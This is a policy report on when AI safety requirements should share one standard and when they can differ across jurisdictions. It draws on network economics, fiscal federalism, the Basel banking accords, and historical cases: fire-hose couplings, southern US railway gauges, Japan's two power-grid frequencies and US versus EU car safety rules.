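# Which AI safety requirements need a single uniform standard and which can vary

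## What a uniform standard is and when differences cost something

AI safety requirements are rules that governments impose on companies, or companies impose on themselves, to prevent harm from artificial intelligence. They cover reporting failures, testing models, marking AI-generated content, documenting how a model works, and deciding how much risk to accept. Many authorities are now writing these rules at the same time, and the rules often differ. Some of these divergences (differences between the requirements that jurisdictions or companies apply to the same matter) do damage, while others can last for decades without hurting anyone.

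Suppose an AI system fails and harms people in two countries. Both regulators want to know what happened, when, with which model, and to how many people, but one asks for a spreadsheet that counts "affected users" and the other for a web form that counts "injured persons". The company has to do the paperwork twice during the emergency, and the regulators can't combine their cases to see whether the same fault has turned up elsewhere. Now suppose the regulators agree on every fact, but one fines the company a million euros and the other sends a warning letter. No information is lost, and each country has applied its own law. The difference in penalties matters only if the milder country attracts careless companies whose products then do harm in the stricter one.

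### Ways to handle a difference

A uniform standard is one rule, method or format that everyone concerned must follow in the same form. It would remove both differences, but it is the most demanding remedy available.

| Approach | What everyone shares | What may still differ |
|---|---|---|
| Identical rule | The whole requirement, in the same form | Nothing |
| Floor | A common minimum that anyone may exceed | Anything stricter |
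| Ceiling | A common maximum that forbids stricter local rules | Anything milder |
| Common format | Agreed fields, vocabulary and file structure for information | What each authority does with the information |
| Mutual recognition | An agreement to accept a test or certificate made under another jurisdiction's system | The tests and the rules behind them |
| Converter | A device, table or program that translates between two standards | Both standards |
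| No coordination | Nothing | Everything |

A floor and a ceiling set at the same level amount to an identical rule. In the United States, a ceiling usually comes through preemption, in which federal law overrides state law. Congress can also preempt state rules without replacing them with a federal rule, which leaves a ceiling but no floor.

Mutual recognition depends on countries trusting each other's certification. If one country certifies products after a cursory look, companies can use its certificate to avoid other countries' rules. Under European privacy law, the EU guards against this by first judging whether a foreign country protects data adequately. *When AI Rules Diverge* (2026), a Völkerrechtsblog post by the law student Aryan Sharma, suggests extending this approach to AI safety standards.

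### The layers of a requirement

Most requirements are uniform in some layers and divergent in others. The layers are the format, the method, the trigger or deadline, the threshold, and the decision or penalty that follows. In drink-driving law, the format is the units and fields on the test certificate, and the method is how alcohol in breath or blood is measured. The trigger is when the police may demand a test, and the threshold is how much alcohol is too much. The penalty might be a fine in one country and prison in another.

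Two countries that use the same units and method can understand each other's results even if one sets its limit at 0.5 grams per liter and the other at 0.8. If both set the limit at 0.5 but measure it differently, they cannot be sure that their limits are the same. Agreement on a threshold is therefore of little use until the parties agree on a method, while agreement on format and method is useful even if they never agree on anything else.

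### What matching is worth

The economics of compatibility starts with network effects, which occur when a good becomes more useful as more people use it. The first example in Katz and Shapiro's *Network Externalities, Competition, and Compatibility* (1985) is the telephone, whose value to a buyer depends on how many other households and businesses have joined the network. In their model, a buyer will pay up to r + v(y), where r is what the product is worth to that buyer on its own and v(y) is the extra value of a network that the buyer expects to have y users. v(y) rises with y, but more and more slowly. If two firms' products work together, y counts both firms' customers instead of just one firm's, so every user gains even though neither product has improved.

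Linking two networks benefits users of the smaller one more. Suppose, purely for illustration, that v(y) is the square root of y, and that one network has 100 users and the other has 10. Linking them raises the network value for each user of the small network from about 3.2 to 10.5, and for each user of the large one from 10 to 10.5. Katz and Shapiro found that firms with large networks or strong reputations tend to oppose compatibility even when society would be better off with it, while firms with small networks tend to favor it, sometimes even when its costs exceed its benefits. By the same reasoning, a jurisdiction with a very large market has less to gain than its neighbors from giving up its own form.

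Parties who all want a common standard may still fail to agree on one. Farrell and Simcoe (2011), in *Four Paths to Compatibility*, describe the problem as a game between two players who prefer different technologies. If each adopts its own favorite, each receives a payoff B. If both adopt the same technology, each receives a larger payoff C, and the player whose favorite won also receives a bonus D. When D is close to zero, a meeting will settle the matter, but when D is large, each player pushes hard for its own version even though both want agreement. For companies, D comes from things like patents, a head start on the design, and customers who already use the old product. For regulators, it comes from the databases and statutes they already have in place.

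Once a standard is in place, leaving it can be hard. *Standardization, Compatibility, and Innovation* (Farrell and Saloner, 1985) finds that the benefits of standardization can trap an industry in an inferior standard when a better one is available. This does not happen if the firms have identical preferences and complete information, because each can count on the rest to follow it to the better standard. If they are unsure of one another, each may wait for someone else to move first, and the industry can stay where it is. Farrell and Saloner call this "excess inertia". Economists disagree about how often it happens. Farrell and Simcoe describe the long argument over the QWERTY keyboard, which some economists cite as an inferior design that won and others regard as a poorly supported myth. They also note how hard it is to find a natural experiment that would settle the question.

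Law probably makes inertia worse, since a company cannot abandon a legally required format on its own. Farrell and Simcoe see little controversy in government involvement when coordination brings large gains and there is little room for innovation or doubt about the best solution, as with daylight saving time and driving on the right. In highly technical fields, they warn that the government may lack expertise or be captured by the industry, and that the field may get locked in to whatever the government backed.

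### Converters and the number of translators

A converter lets both sides keep what they have, so neither bears the full burden of switching. They can also skip negotiating a shared standard, because each can publish its own specification and leave the other to build the converter.

Farrell and Simcoe also describe cases in which converters worked poorly or were blocked. Word processors read one another's files, but often imperfectly. When Atari developed a converter so that its customers could play games written for Nintendo's console, Nintendo blocked it by asserting intellectual property in an encryption chip. Driver software, which translates between an operating system and a printer or keyboard, is widely considered the most common cause of system failures. According to *The Economics of Networks*, a 1992 model by Farrell and Saloner assumes that a system patched together with an adapter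 gives its user less benefit than a fully compatible one. A tolerable converter can also remove the pressure to agree on something better, so everyone keeps using a mediocre one.

A common format also reduces the number of converters needed. If six authorities each use their own form, every pair needs a two-way converter, for a total of 15 (6 × 5 ÷ 2). If they agree on a common format, each authority needs only one converter between that format and its own form, for a total of 6. For twelve authorities, the totals are 66 and 12. When one of the six authorities revises its form, somebody has to rewrite five converters without a common format, but only one with it.

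With only two authorities, a common format requires two translators, while direct translation requires one. In larger groups, a common format still means that every report is translated twice instead of once, which gives information two chances to be lost. Neither kind of translator can supply a fact that the original form had no field for, so the choice of fields matters more than the software.

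### What differences are worth

The classic case for local choice comes from public finance. Oates (2002), in *Assignment of Responsibilities and Fiscal Federalism*, considers services whose benefits stay within one district. If each district chooses the level of service that suits its residents' demand and its own costs, total welfare can be significantly higher than under a single national level. The gain depends partly on how much demand and costs vary between districts. Oates formalized this idea in 1972 as the Decentralization Theorem. He doubts that a central government would tailor the service to each district, as a perfectly informed one could in principle, because it does not know what residents of each district want and faces political pressure to treat districts equally.

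Responsibility should go to the lowest level of government whose territory includes both the benefits and the costs. A town can be responsible for its park because both fall within the town, but if people can misuse an AI model in one country to attack another, some of the costs fall outside the first country's territory.

Critics of local choice often predict a race to the bottom, in which governments weaken their rules to compete for investment. Oates found the theory inconclusive, since competition leads to such a race in some models and is efficient in others. The evidence he had went against the prediction. After the Reagan administration handed some environmental responsibilities to the states in the 1980s, studies found no decline in pollution control spending or environmental quality. One simulation of tax competition put the typical loss at about three cents per dollar of revenue.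 These findings about pollution and taxes may not apply to AI, because a company can move a training run to another data center more easily than it can move a steel mill. United Nations University's *The AI Governance Arbitrage* (2026), an essay by Tshilidzi Marwala, predicts that AI developers will shift work to permissive countries, but does not name one that has. A race to the bottom in AI rules remains a plausible risk, but no case has been documented.

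A later paper, *Tobin Meets Oates*, adds the possibility that people care whether everyone gets a decent amount of some service, wherever they live. For a relevant range of such preferences, the most efficient of the systems it analyzes is a floor, a central minimum that local governments may exceed with their own money.

Banking gives a different reason to be wary of uniformity, because a flawed shared rule can lead many banks to take the same risk. The Basel Accords are international standards for how much capital, mainly shareholders' money that can absorb losses, a bank must hold. Romano (2019), in *Pitfalls of Global Harmonization of Systemic Risk Regulation*, explains how the requirement was calculated before the 2008 crisis. The basic rate was 8 percent, multiplied by a weight for the riskiness of the asset. A bank had to hold $80 against a $1,000 business loan, $40 against a home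 mortgage of the same size, and $16 against the same amount of highly rated securities backed by mortgages. The capital required for a $1,000 mortgage could therefore support $2,500 of mortgage securities, and banks in many countries bought them. When American house prices fell, these banks all held the same kind of asset as it lost value, and their similar risk models led them to sell it at the same time. "When regulation harmonizes, flawed policies can magnify systemic risk," Romano said in a lecture reported in *Is Making Banks Follow the Same Rules a Bad Idea?* (Global Network for Advanced Management, 2015).

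She acknowledges that bankers may herd without any regulator's encouragement and that diverse rules would not prevent every crisis. Some uniform rules would have been harmless. A plain leverage ratio, for example, limits borrowing whatever the bank invests in, so it gives banks no reason to favor mortgages. Her own account also weakens the case for allowing different rules, because regulators may not use that freedom. Basel set a minimum, and American regulators could have demanded more capital against subprime mortgages. They did not, partly because both political parties wanted to expand home ownership.

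Still, two parts of the argument hold up well. A rule that steers everyone toward the same strategy spreads one regulator's mistake to everyone, and a rule that dozens of countries must jointly revise is slow to correct. Goodhart and Wagner (2012), in *Regulators should encourage more diversity in the financial system*, complained that even the reformed accord, Basel III, overlooked how alike the big banks had become. Uniform standards can also fit some countries poorly. Beck, Jones and Knaack (2019), in *Mind the gap*, point out that a small group of regulators, largely from rich countries, writes the Basel standards, and that poorer countries face substantial costs and risks when they adopt them without adapting them. Many do so anyway, partly out of concern for their reputation.

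### Five tests

This literature yields five questions to ask of any requirement. The selection and wording are this report's own.

1. Must things connect, or must authorities pool data across borders? If so, the format has to match, and usually the method too. If nothing needs to fit together, matching buys little beyond convenience.
2. Is a converter cheap, and fast enough in an emergency? A translation that takes a week is fine for an annual report and useless while a failure is still spreading.
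3. Does one party's laxity harm others? Oates's case for local choice then loses its footing, and there is reason for at least a floor.
4. Do local conditions or values differ? The more they do, the more a single rule costs the people whom it fits badly.
5. Is the right answer known well enough to fix? Driving on the right passes easily. Basel's risk weights looked as if they passed in 1988, when mortgages went to borrowers with good credit, and stopped passing once banks began to package subprime loans.

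The tests apply to each layer separately. For the two regulators with different forms, the first test supports a common format, and the second supports having it ready before anything goes wrong. No local value depends on the order of the fields. The two regulators with different penalties have nothing that needs to connect, and their values plainly differ, so only the third test could justify interference.

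The difficult cases are those where the tests conflict. Rules for frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models, may well be among them. A serious failure could cross borders, which is a reason for a common rule, but nobody knows with much confidence what that rule should be. A floor is the obvious compromise, because it restrains the laxest party and leaves everyone else free to try something stricter. But a floor can still reward the wrong things, as Basel's did.

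### Positions in AI policy

Some lawmakers want a single national set of AI rules. In June 2026 Representatives Lori Trahan, a Democrat, and Jay Obernolte, a Republican, proposed a draft that would preempt state AI laws for three years (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). It would also write existing federal programs into law (Kelley, *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years*, 2026). The privacy group EPIC has contested every federal move toward preemption since December 2025, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026).

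The economic argument for a single rulebook is that it would lower compliance costs, and it is strongest for smaller companies. Marwala notes that a multinational can pay lawyers to follow dozens of regimes. According to Sharma, a mid-sized firm must either stay out of some markets or risk breaking their rules. Neither estimates the cost. Much of it probably comes from duplicated forms and tests, which a common format or mutual recognition could reduce without changing any jurisdiction's thresholds or penalties.

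A second camp wants rules that differ but work together. *Aiming for AI Interoperability* (Faveri, Shank and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes technical interoperability, the connection of systems and services, from regulatory interoperability, which it defines as intentional overlap and consistency between rules. The second definition is loose enough to cover both countries that adopt the same standard word for word and countries that merely align their policies with the same international principles, though these arrangements get very different results under the fifth test. Marwala is more specific. He thinks a single global regulator is unlikely, and proposes mutual recognition of core safety standards, national laws aligned with international technical standards, and auditable "governance passports" that record how developers train and test their models. He also cites the Basel Accords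 as a precedent for successful coordination, while Romano treats them as a warning. Both readings have some support, since Basel gave regulators a common vocabulary for bank capital but set the wrong weights.

Politics may limit how far countries can harmonize their rules. Lancieri (2025) argues in *AI regulation* that governments and companies will have to trade off the risk of regulatory arbitrage, in which firms seek out the mildest rules, against the risk of fragmentation. Countries with similar interests may form clubs and harmonize among themselves, but Lancieri expects obstacles even there because the stakes are high and national interests differ.

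One argument for deliberate experimentation is that governments can learn from differences in their rules. Oates quotes James Bryce, who wrote in 1888 that federalism lets a people try experiments "which could not safely be tried in a large centralised country", and notes that several American policies began in states or cities and became national after they had worked. Romano's *For Diversity in the International Regulation of Financial Institutions* (2014) proposes a more cautious version for banks. A country that wanted to depart from the Basel rules would submit its plan to its peers for review. If they approved, they would monitor the effect on global systemic risk and withdraw permission if the risk rose. American states can pass AI laws without such approval, so they can start experiments more quickly, although these are also harder to stop.

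Outsiders can learn from either kind of experiment only if they can compare the results. If one state counts every malfunction as an incident and another counts only deaths, they will not be able to tell which state's rules worked better, even after ten years. So even people who want thresholds and penalties to vary as much as possible have a reason to want the same definitions and measurements everywhere.

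## Fire hoses and railway tracks that had to be made to match

The case for a uniform standard is easiest to make for things that physically connect, because a hose that doesn't fit the hydrant delivers no water. In the nineteenth century, American fire departments and railroads both bought equipment that did not match their neighbors'. Mismatched tracks caused problems for the railroads every day, and the last large group of railroads to convert did so in about 36 hours. Fire departments had trouble only when a fire grew too big for one city to handle, and many of them still carried adapters a century later.

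### The Baltimore fire

The Great Baltimore Fire began in the city's business district on February 7, 1904. *Major U.S. Cities Using National Standard Fire Hydrants* (Seck and Evans, 2004) reports that engine companies from Washington arrived by train within a few hours, but their hoses would not screw onto Baltimore's hydrants. Crews followed from New York, Philadelphia, Harrisburg and other cities, but only some of their hoses fit. Although 1,231 firefighters fought the fire with 57 engines, it burned for thirty hours and destroyed 1,526 buildings on seventy city blocks, and one firefighter died of his injuries.

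It is hard to say how much of the damage the couplings caused. *History*, a web page from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), mentions the loss of a quarter of the city immediately after the sidelined fire trucks. Seck and Evans, who worked at NIST, more cautiously treat the threads as one contributing factor. Neither source estimates what would have burned if every hose had fit.

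Hose couplings differed between cities because manufacturers patented their hydrants, including the threads, and a city that had bought one design could not easily switch to a competitor's. In 1904 a researcher at the National Bureau of Standards (now NIST) counted about 600 sizes and variations of coupling across the country. Nobody noticed the differences on an ordinary day because each city's hoses fit its own hydrants. Late that year, an employee fighting a small fire on the Bureau's own grounds discovered that the hoses in the north building could not be joined to those in the south building.

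### Choosing a thread

Fire chiefs had known about the problem for decades. A great fire in Boston had exposed it in 1872, and the following year the chiefs called for a standard coupling at their first national convention, in Baltimore. According to the Bureau of Standards' *National Standard Hose Couplings and Fittings for Public Fire Service* (1917), their association endorsed eight threads per inch in 1875, admitted in 1878 that departments had not carried out its recommendation, then endorsed six threads in 1879 and roughly seven and a half in 1891. A resolution at the 1890 convention called the exact dimensions "of far less importance than the question of having some one thread".

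That was true of firefighting in general, but each city still had a strong interest in which thread became the standard, since cities already using it would not have to replace anything. In Farrell and Simcoe's terms, this advantage was the bonus D that makes agreement hard.

The National Fire Protection Association, a private body that writes fire safety standards, settled on 7½ threads per inch for the common 2½-inch hose in 1905. The Bureau thought six threads would be stronger, but most cities used seven, seven and a half or eight. A mechanic with an adjustable cutting tool could alter many of those couplings to fit the new standard without taking them off the hose. The committee calculated that over 70 percent of the 2½-inch couplings in use could be adapted cheaply, so it gave up some mechanical quality for a standard that most cities could afford.

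St. Louis, which had six threads, could not use the cheaper method but converted anyway. City employees changed more than 11,000 hydrant outlets, many of them by hand with a cold chisel, at an average of $2.82 each, or about $31,000 in all. Springfield, Massachusetts, converted 1,350 hydrants in the winter of 1910–11 for about $1 per outlet, not counting the wages of its regular waterworks staff. East St. Louis then matched its larger neighbor because it would have to call on that city in a disaster, and three smaller towns around Springfield likewise matched Springfield. Katz and Shapiro's model predicts this pattern, with the smaller network gaining more from the link.

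New York had an enormous stock of eight-thread equipment, and the Bureau suspected that the city might not want to change. Progress was slow nationally. At the start of 1917, the Bureau knew of 897 places with conforming couplings, in a country with some 8,000 cities and towns, and more than half of the 897 had them before the standard existed.

### A century of adapters

In 2004 Seck and Evans checked the hydrants of the 48 largest American cities. A standard hydrant has two small outlets for hoses and one large outlet that supplies a fire engine's pump.

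| Hydrants in 2004 | Cities |
|---|---|
| Both kinds of outlet standard | 18 |
| Only the hose outlets standard | 22 |
| Only the pump outlet standard | 3 |
| Neither standard | 5 |

Baltimore was among the 18. New York's hose outlets still had eight threads per inch.

Adapters solve most of the problem of mismatched fittings. Maryland fire departments near the border with Washington, D.C., carry them because the capital's hydrants have a smaller pump outlet. Section 13025.5 of the California Health and Safety Code requires San Francisco fire engines that normally work near the city's boundaries to carry at least eight adapters, so that San Francisco and its neighbors can use each other's hydrants.

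A metal ring that joins two different threads is a very good converter. It is cheap, works in seconds and lets the water through unchanged, but fire crews must have the right one on the truck. On October 20, 1991, a wind-driven fire swept through the hills of Oakland, California, and visiting engines with standard 2½-inch couplings could not connect to the city's 3-inch hydrant outlets. The fire killed 25 people and did about $1.5 billion in damage. The *East Bay Hills Fire Report* by Cal OES, the state's emergency services office, includes "Hydrant Adapter Policy Modification Needed" among its lessons. The same list covers roofing, vegetation, overloaded telephone lines and incompatible radio communications, so the couplings were again one failure among several. Oakland later replaced all its hydrants with standard ones.

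Oakland appears on the Bureau's 1917 list of cities with standard couplings. Perhaps its hoses met the standard and its hydrants did not, or the city departed from the standard later. Either way, being on the list did not guarantee that another fire department's hose would fit in 1991.

Hose couplings have to match across the area from which help might come, which in 1904 stretched from Washington to New York. They don't have to match nationwide, because Boston's crews will never need a hydrant in Phoenix. The fires also showed that years without trouble are little evidence of how much harm a difference can do when it matters only in emergencies. Japan's divided power grid later showed the same thing. Regulators who plan to translate one another's AI incident reports are also relying on a kind of adapter, and they won't find out in an ordinary year whether it works.

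### Moving the southern rails

Railroad companies could see in their accounts what mismatched tracks cost them. The first American lines served local needs, and each company's chief engineer chose the gauge, the distance between the rails. Gross (2019), in *Collusive Investments in Technological Compatibility*, counts four gauges built in the 1830s, from 4 feet 8½ inches to 5 feet, and three wider ones added in the 1840s. By the Civil War the country had nine regions, each with a different main gauge from its neighbors. Over the next two decades most of them converted to 4 feet 8½ inches because it already had the most track, although engineers tended to think a wider gauge would be faster and more stable. By the early 1880s the South, at 5 feet, was the only large exception.

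In the 1850s a break in gauge held up freight for a full day while laborers moved it from one train to another by hand and crane. By the 1870s the railroads had a converter, a steam hoist that lifted each car off its wheeled undercarriage so the crew could roll one of the other gauge into its place. This took a few minutes per car, but a whole train took much longer and might have to wait its turn. The railroads also had to keep yards full of spare undercarriages, and a car on a mismatched undercarriage damaged the track, had to travel slowly and could tip over on curves. Unlike a hose adapter, which a fire department buys once, the hoist cost the railroads money for every car. One southern company, the Cincinnati, New Orleans & Texas Pacific, spent $32,365 on its breaks in gauge in 1884, not counting delays and lost business. Its net income that year was only $9,210.

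No railroad in the interior of the South could solve this alone. Gross models two companies on a single line, one at the northern border and one farther south. If only the border company converts, the break moves down the line to the point where the two meet. If only the southern company converts, freight crosses two breaks instead of one, and both companies lose. If the cost of conversion falls within a certain range, there are two stable outcomes: both convert, or neither does. Excess inertia, in Farrell and Saloner's sense, is the danger of staying stuck where neither converts.

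The southern companies already coordinated through a cartel, the Southern Railway & Steamship Association. It was founded in 1875 after a series of price wars, and it fixed freight rates and divided the traffic among its members, which was legal at the time. The members decided on conversion at their annual convention in July 1885 and settled the details the following February. They chose 4 feet 9 inches to match the Pennsylvania Railroad, an important connection. Trains could pass freely between that gauge and the national one, which was half an inch narrower.

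In the weeks beforehand, crews prepared the track and refitted some of the cars and locomotives. Traffic stopped on the evening of May 30, 1886, and teams of workers moved one rail three inches inward along the lines. By midday on June 1 they had converted 13,000 miles of track. The share of southern track that matched the rest of the country rose from 29 percent in 1885 to 92 percent in 1887.

### Who kept the savings

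Gross used the cartel's records to measure how the change affected trade. The cartel tracked how much freight each member carried so it could police the agreed shares, and some of its tables survive. They cover merchandise shipped from Boston, New York, Philadelphia and Baltimore to 13 destinations in Georgia and Alabama. Gross followed these 52 routes for three years before the conversion and four years after it.

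He compares railroads with steamships, before and after the conversion, on short and long routes. Ships sailed around the breaks in gauge, so the conversion did not directly change their costs. A break added the same cost to a rail trip whatever its length, so it made up a larger share of the cost of a short trip. If the conversion mattered, railroads should have gained on ships after 1886, most of all on the shortest routes.

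Rail traffic increased more on shorter routes. In Gross's basic estimate, the change in the logarithm of rail traffic is 1.658 − 0.227*d*, where *d* is the route's length in hundreds of miles. The effect is large at 500 miles and disappears at about 730. Gross estimates that rail traffic on the shortest route rose by 50 percent and steamship traffic fell by 30 percent. Steamships are an imperfect comparison group because they lost some of the freight that the railroads gained, so Gross also analyzed market shares and found much the same result. On the shortest quarter of routes, the railroads' average share rose from 40 to 56 percent.

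The conversion did not increase total shipments. Freight grew somewhat on both short and long routes, but no faster on the short ones, where the conversion should have helped most. Prices hardly changed either. Gross compared 468 freight rates from shortly before the conversion with those a year after it and found only a handful of changes, all small increases. Investors seem to have expected the railroads to keep the savings. By the end of June 1886, shares in the Louisville & Nashville, which connected the South to other regions, had risen 17 percentage points more than the movement of other railroad stocks would have predicted.

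Gross ties the flat totals to collusive pricing. In his model, a cartel that removes a break in gauge passes on only a quarter of the saving per ton, and it passes on nothing if agreeing on new rates is too difficult. The association's rate meetings required unanimity and almost always deadlocked. Collusion may not explain everything, though. In the model, competition between a railroad and a steamship line would have increased total shipments by less than twice as much as a cartel that adjusted its prices. Much of the explanation is therefore that the cartel did not adjust them at all.

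Gross suggests two other possibilities. Four years may have been too short for trade to grow, or shippers may have been more willing to change carriers than to send more goods. His sample also leaves out freight from the Midwest, which was growing quickly but which the cartel did not record until 1887. And customers who switched from ship to rail at unchanged prices presumably gained something, such as faster delivery. The study is good evidence that a common standard can shift business between companies without lowering prices, but weaker evidence that the public gained nothing.

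The same doubt applies to the promised savings from a single AI rulebook. Customers benefit from lower compliance costs only if AI companies compete hard enough to pass the savings on.

### Agreement, payment and delay

The cartel may have helped the conversion by keeping railroads from cutting prices, which also limited the benefits to customers. In Gross's model, railroads that compete for the same freight cut their prices until the savings from converting are gone. Because this would leave them unable to recover the cost of moving the rails, they never move them. Gross grants that the South might have converted eventually without the cartel, more slowly and in pieces. Two large lines, the Illinois Central and the Mobile & Ohio, had already converted by themselves in 1881 and 1885.

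The railroads paid for the work, which Gross estimates at $1.2 million or more, or about $92 per mile. For the Cincinnati, New Orleans & Texas Pacific, the conversion cost 1.6 times its annual spending on breaks in gauge, so it paid for itself in under two years. Cities could expect no such return. A city that recut its couplings spent its own money to prepare for a fire that might never come, and part of the benefit went to neighbors whose hydrants its crews could now use. No fire chiefs' convention could force a city to pay, and none could reimburse it. In 1880 the chiefs appealed to state legislatures to make their standard compulsory.

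Neither group chose the design its engineers considered best. Under the fifth test, they hardly needed to know the right answer, because any workable thread or gauge would do as long as everyone used it. The same reasoning does not apply to a rule about how much risk to accept, because a poor choice there stays poor however many people adopt it.

Waiting probably made the railroads' conversion more expensive. By Gross's figures, the South had about 12,900 miles of nonstandard track in 1881 and about 14,700 in 1885, because companies kept building. But waiting also helped the South, because by 1886 every other region had settled on one gauge, so it knew which network it was joining, and the two early converters had shown how to do the work. The fire departments learned nothing comparable by waiting, since the thread they needed had been specified since 1905. Oakland replaced its hydrants more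 than eighty years after St. Louis had finished the same job.

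## Power grids and car safety rules that stayed different

The southern railroads and many American cities paid to match their neighbors, but Japan's electric companies and the regulators who write car safety rules in the United States and Europe never did. The split between Japan's eastern and western grids did little harm for about a century, until an earthquake left Tokyo short of power and the west could send very little. Having two sets of car rules has never caused such an emergency, though it probably raises prices. Each set seems to protect people better than the other in some crashes.

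### Two frequencies in one country

The current in a household socket keeps reversing direction, and its frequency in hertz is the number of complete cycles per second. Eastern Japan, including Tokyo, runs at 50 hertz, and western Japan, including Osaka, runs at 60. In the nineteenth century, Tokyo's electricity entrepreneurs bought generating equipment mainly from Germany, while those in western Japan bought theirs from the United States.

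All the generators on an ordinary grid turn in step, so engineers cannot connect a 50-hertz grid directly to a 60-hertz one. A converter station links them by turning 50-hertz alternating current into direct current, which has no frequency, and then turning that into 60-hertz alternating current. Power can also flow the other way. Hitachi's *日立製周波数変換設備を用いた中部電力パワーグリッド飛騨変換所が完成* (2021) describes the Hida–Shinano link, where an 89-kilometer direct-current line joins a station on each grid and can carry 900 megawatts.

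The split was tolerable because each half of the country had its own power plants and could normally meet its own demand. A family moving from Osaka to Tokyo might have to replace a washing machine, but large amounts of electricity seldom had to pass between the two halves. Even when an earthquake shut down a seven-reactor nuclear plant in 2007, TEPCO, which supplies the Tokyo area, only had to cut supply to some large business customers, by 150 to 200 megawatts. Unifying the frequencies would have meant replacing equipment across half the country, and the benefit in an ordinary year was too small to justify the expense. In 2011 experts put the cost at up to tens of trillions of yen.

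### March 2011

The earthquake and tsunami of March 11, 2011 shut down eleven reactors and took 9.7 gigawatts (GW) off the eastern grid, according to Tweney's *How a Legacy From the 1800s Is Making Tokyo Dark Today*. The disaster also damaged other plants, including TEPCO's largest coal-fired one. SIEW's *The problematic state of Japan's electricity system* (2011), an article from the organizers of a Singapore energy conference, estimates that TEPCO had about 42 GW of its 64.5 GW of capacity left, not counting plants mothballed before the earthquake. Some of the 42 GW was down for maintenance, and on March 28 TEPCO had only 37 GW running, including power borrowed from other utilities.

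For Monday, March 14, TEPCO forecast demand of 41 GW and supply of 31 GW. Japan's three converter stations could together carry about 1 GW, so they could fill only about a tenth of the gap, however much electricity the western companies had to spare. Tohoku Electric, TEPCO's neighbor on the 50-hertz side, also had badly damaged plants.

That Monday TEPCO began three-hour rolling blackouts, according to World Nuclear News' *Rolling blackouts as Japanese efforts continue*. Scientific American's *Japan's two incompatible power grids make disaster recovery harder* describes how factories could not run properly when the power went off for part of each day, and how workers had trouble getting to their shifts. That summer the government imposed legal limits on electricity use in the Tokyo and Tohoku areas.

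A single frequency would not have prevented all of this. Chubu and Kansai, neighboring regions that both run at 60 hertz, still have a link of only about 3 GW, because regions need transmission lines between them even when they share a frequency. With a link of that size to the west, and enough spare power there to fill it, Tokyo would have had a shortage of about 7 GW on March 14 instead of 9. A unified grid might have developed much stronger links over a century, but that is a guess. The split clearly made the shortage worse, though nobody can say by how much.

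### A bigger converter

In April 2012 a government study group proposed raising the converters' capacity to 2.1 GW by fiscal 2020 and to 3 GW as soon as possible after that, according to OCCTO, which coordinates Japan's regional grids. The Hida–Shinano link opened in March 2021, ten years after the earthquake, and raised the total to 2.1 GW from the 1.2 GW given in IEA's *Japan Electricity Security Policy*.

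The last 900 megawatts are proving slower and more expensive. The plan put their cost at ¥183.7 billion, but by March 2026 the companies doing the work expected to spend ¥215.0 billion. In September 2025, OCCTO's *進捗中の広域系統整備計画の工事費について* (2025) still gave March 2028 as the completion date and attributed much of the extra cost to higher prices for materials and labor, storm damage and problems with landowners. A year later, OCCTO's *広域系統整備計画の進捗状況について* (2026) moved completion to November 2031, more than twenty years after the earthquake. Land negotiations for one power line had taken so long that the builder decided to start compulsory purchase proceedings. *The construction and system study of the Higashi Shimizu frequency converter station* (2026) gives an earlier start date, 2028, for 600 of the 900 megawatts.

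At OCCTO's latest figure of ¥215.0 billion, new converter capacity costs about ¥239,000 per kilowatt. At that rate, covering the whole 10 GW gap of March 2011 would cost about ¥2.4 trillion. This estimate is rough because only a little over half of the planned budget goes to converters, and the rest goes to lines and substations, whose cost depends on the terrain. It is still far below the tens of trillions of yen that experts mentioned for moving to a single frequency. Japan was probably right to keep both frequencies and rely on converters, but it had sized them for ordinary years and could not expand them in the week when it needed more capacity.

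### Two ways to approve a car

In the United States, carmakers certify that their own vehicles meet the federal safety standards that the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) sets. They do not need the agency's approval before selling a car, but NHTSA buys and tests cars and can order a recall.

Europe uses type approval, in which a government authority approves a model before the manufacturer can sell it. Under a 1958 United Nations agreement, countries adopt common technical regulations for brakes, lights, seat belts and other equipment. If one country's authority approves a part or system under one of these regulations, the other countries that apply the regulation must accept the approval. This mutual recognition covers tests against a shared rule. The United States has not joined the agreement, so a company that wants to sell the same model there and in Europe has to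 satisfy both systems.

The requirements themselves also differ. American rules require a flat mirror on the driver's side, while European rules allow a curved one, which shows more of the next lane but makes cars look farther away. American frontal crash tests include dummies without seat belts, while the United Nations tests use belted ones. Europe requires car fronts that reduce injuries to pedestrians, and the United States does not. The European Transport Safety Council (ETSC), which campaigns for stricter road safety rules, points out this last difference in its *Briefing on risks to the EU vehicle market and road safety*.

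### Which cars protect people better

During trade talks between the EU and the US in the 2010s, carmakers wanted each side to accept the other's cars. Their American trade association paid for a study of whether the cars were equally safe, *Comparing Motor-Vehicle Crash Risk of EU and US Vehicles* (Flannagan, Bálint and colleagues, 2015). The researchers came from the University of Michigan Transportation Research Institute, a Swedish research center at Chalmers University of Technology, and institutes in France and Britain.

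Americans and Europeans have different kinds of crashes, so comparing injury rates alone would have been misleading. The team therefore separated risk, the chance of serious injury in a given crash, from exposure, the mix of crashes people have. It used detailed crash investigations from the United States, Britain, France and Germany, along with a sample from a wider European project. It included only front-seat occupants aged 13 or over, in cars from model year 2003 or later, whose crashes had injured at least one person. A serious injury meant death or a score of at least 3 on the Abbreviated Injury Scale, which runs from 1 to 6.

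The researchers then fitted separate statistical models for American and European cars. Each gives the probability of serious injury as *p* = 1 / (1 + e^(−*z*)), where *z* is a weighted sum of features such as the occupant's age, the direction of impact and the car's sudden change in speed. In front and side crashes, not wearing a seat belt adds 1.498 to *z* in the American model and 0.361 in the European one, which multiplies the odds of serious injury by about 4.5 and 1.4 respectively. They applied both models to a set of American crashes and a set of European crashes to estimate what would have happened if the people in them had been in the other kind of car.

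| Average risk of serious or fatal injury | Cars under US rules | Cars under EU rules |
|---|---|---|
| Front and side crashes in the US | 3.5% | 2.3% |
| Front and side crashes in Europe | 6.5% | 5.2% |
| Rollovers in the US | 7.1% | 12.8% |
| Rollovers in Europe | 6.7% | 10.3% |

In crash data from either continent, European cars did better in front and side crashes, and American cars did better in rollovers. The sizes of these differences are very uncertain. For front and side crashes in the United States, the 95 percent confidence interval runs from a European advantage of 5.1 percentage points to an American advantage of 2.7, and the intervals for the other three comparisons also include zero. Two other methods in the 2015 report gave stronger evidence of real differences. One rejected the hypothesis that the American and European models were the same, and the other found the strongest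 support for a European advantage of 0.4 to 1.8 points in front and side crashes in the United States.

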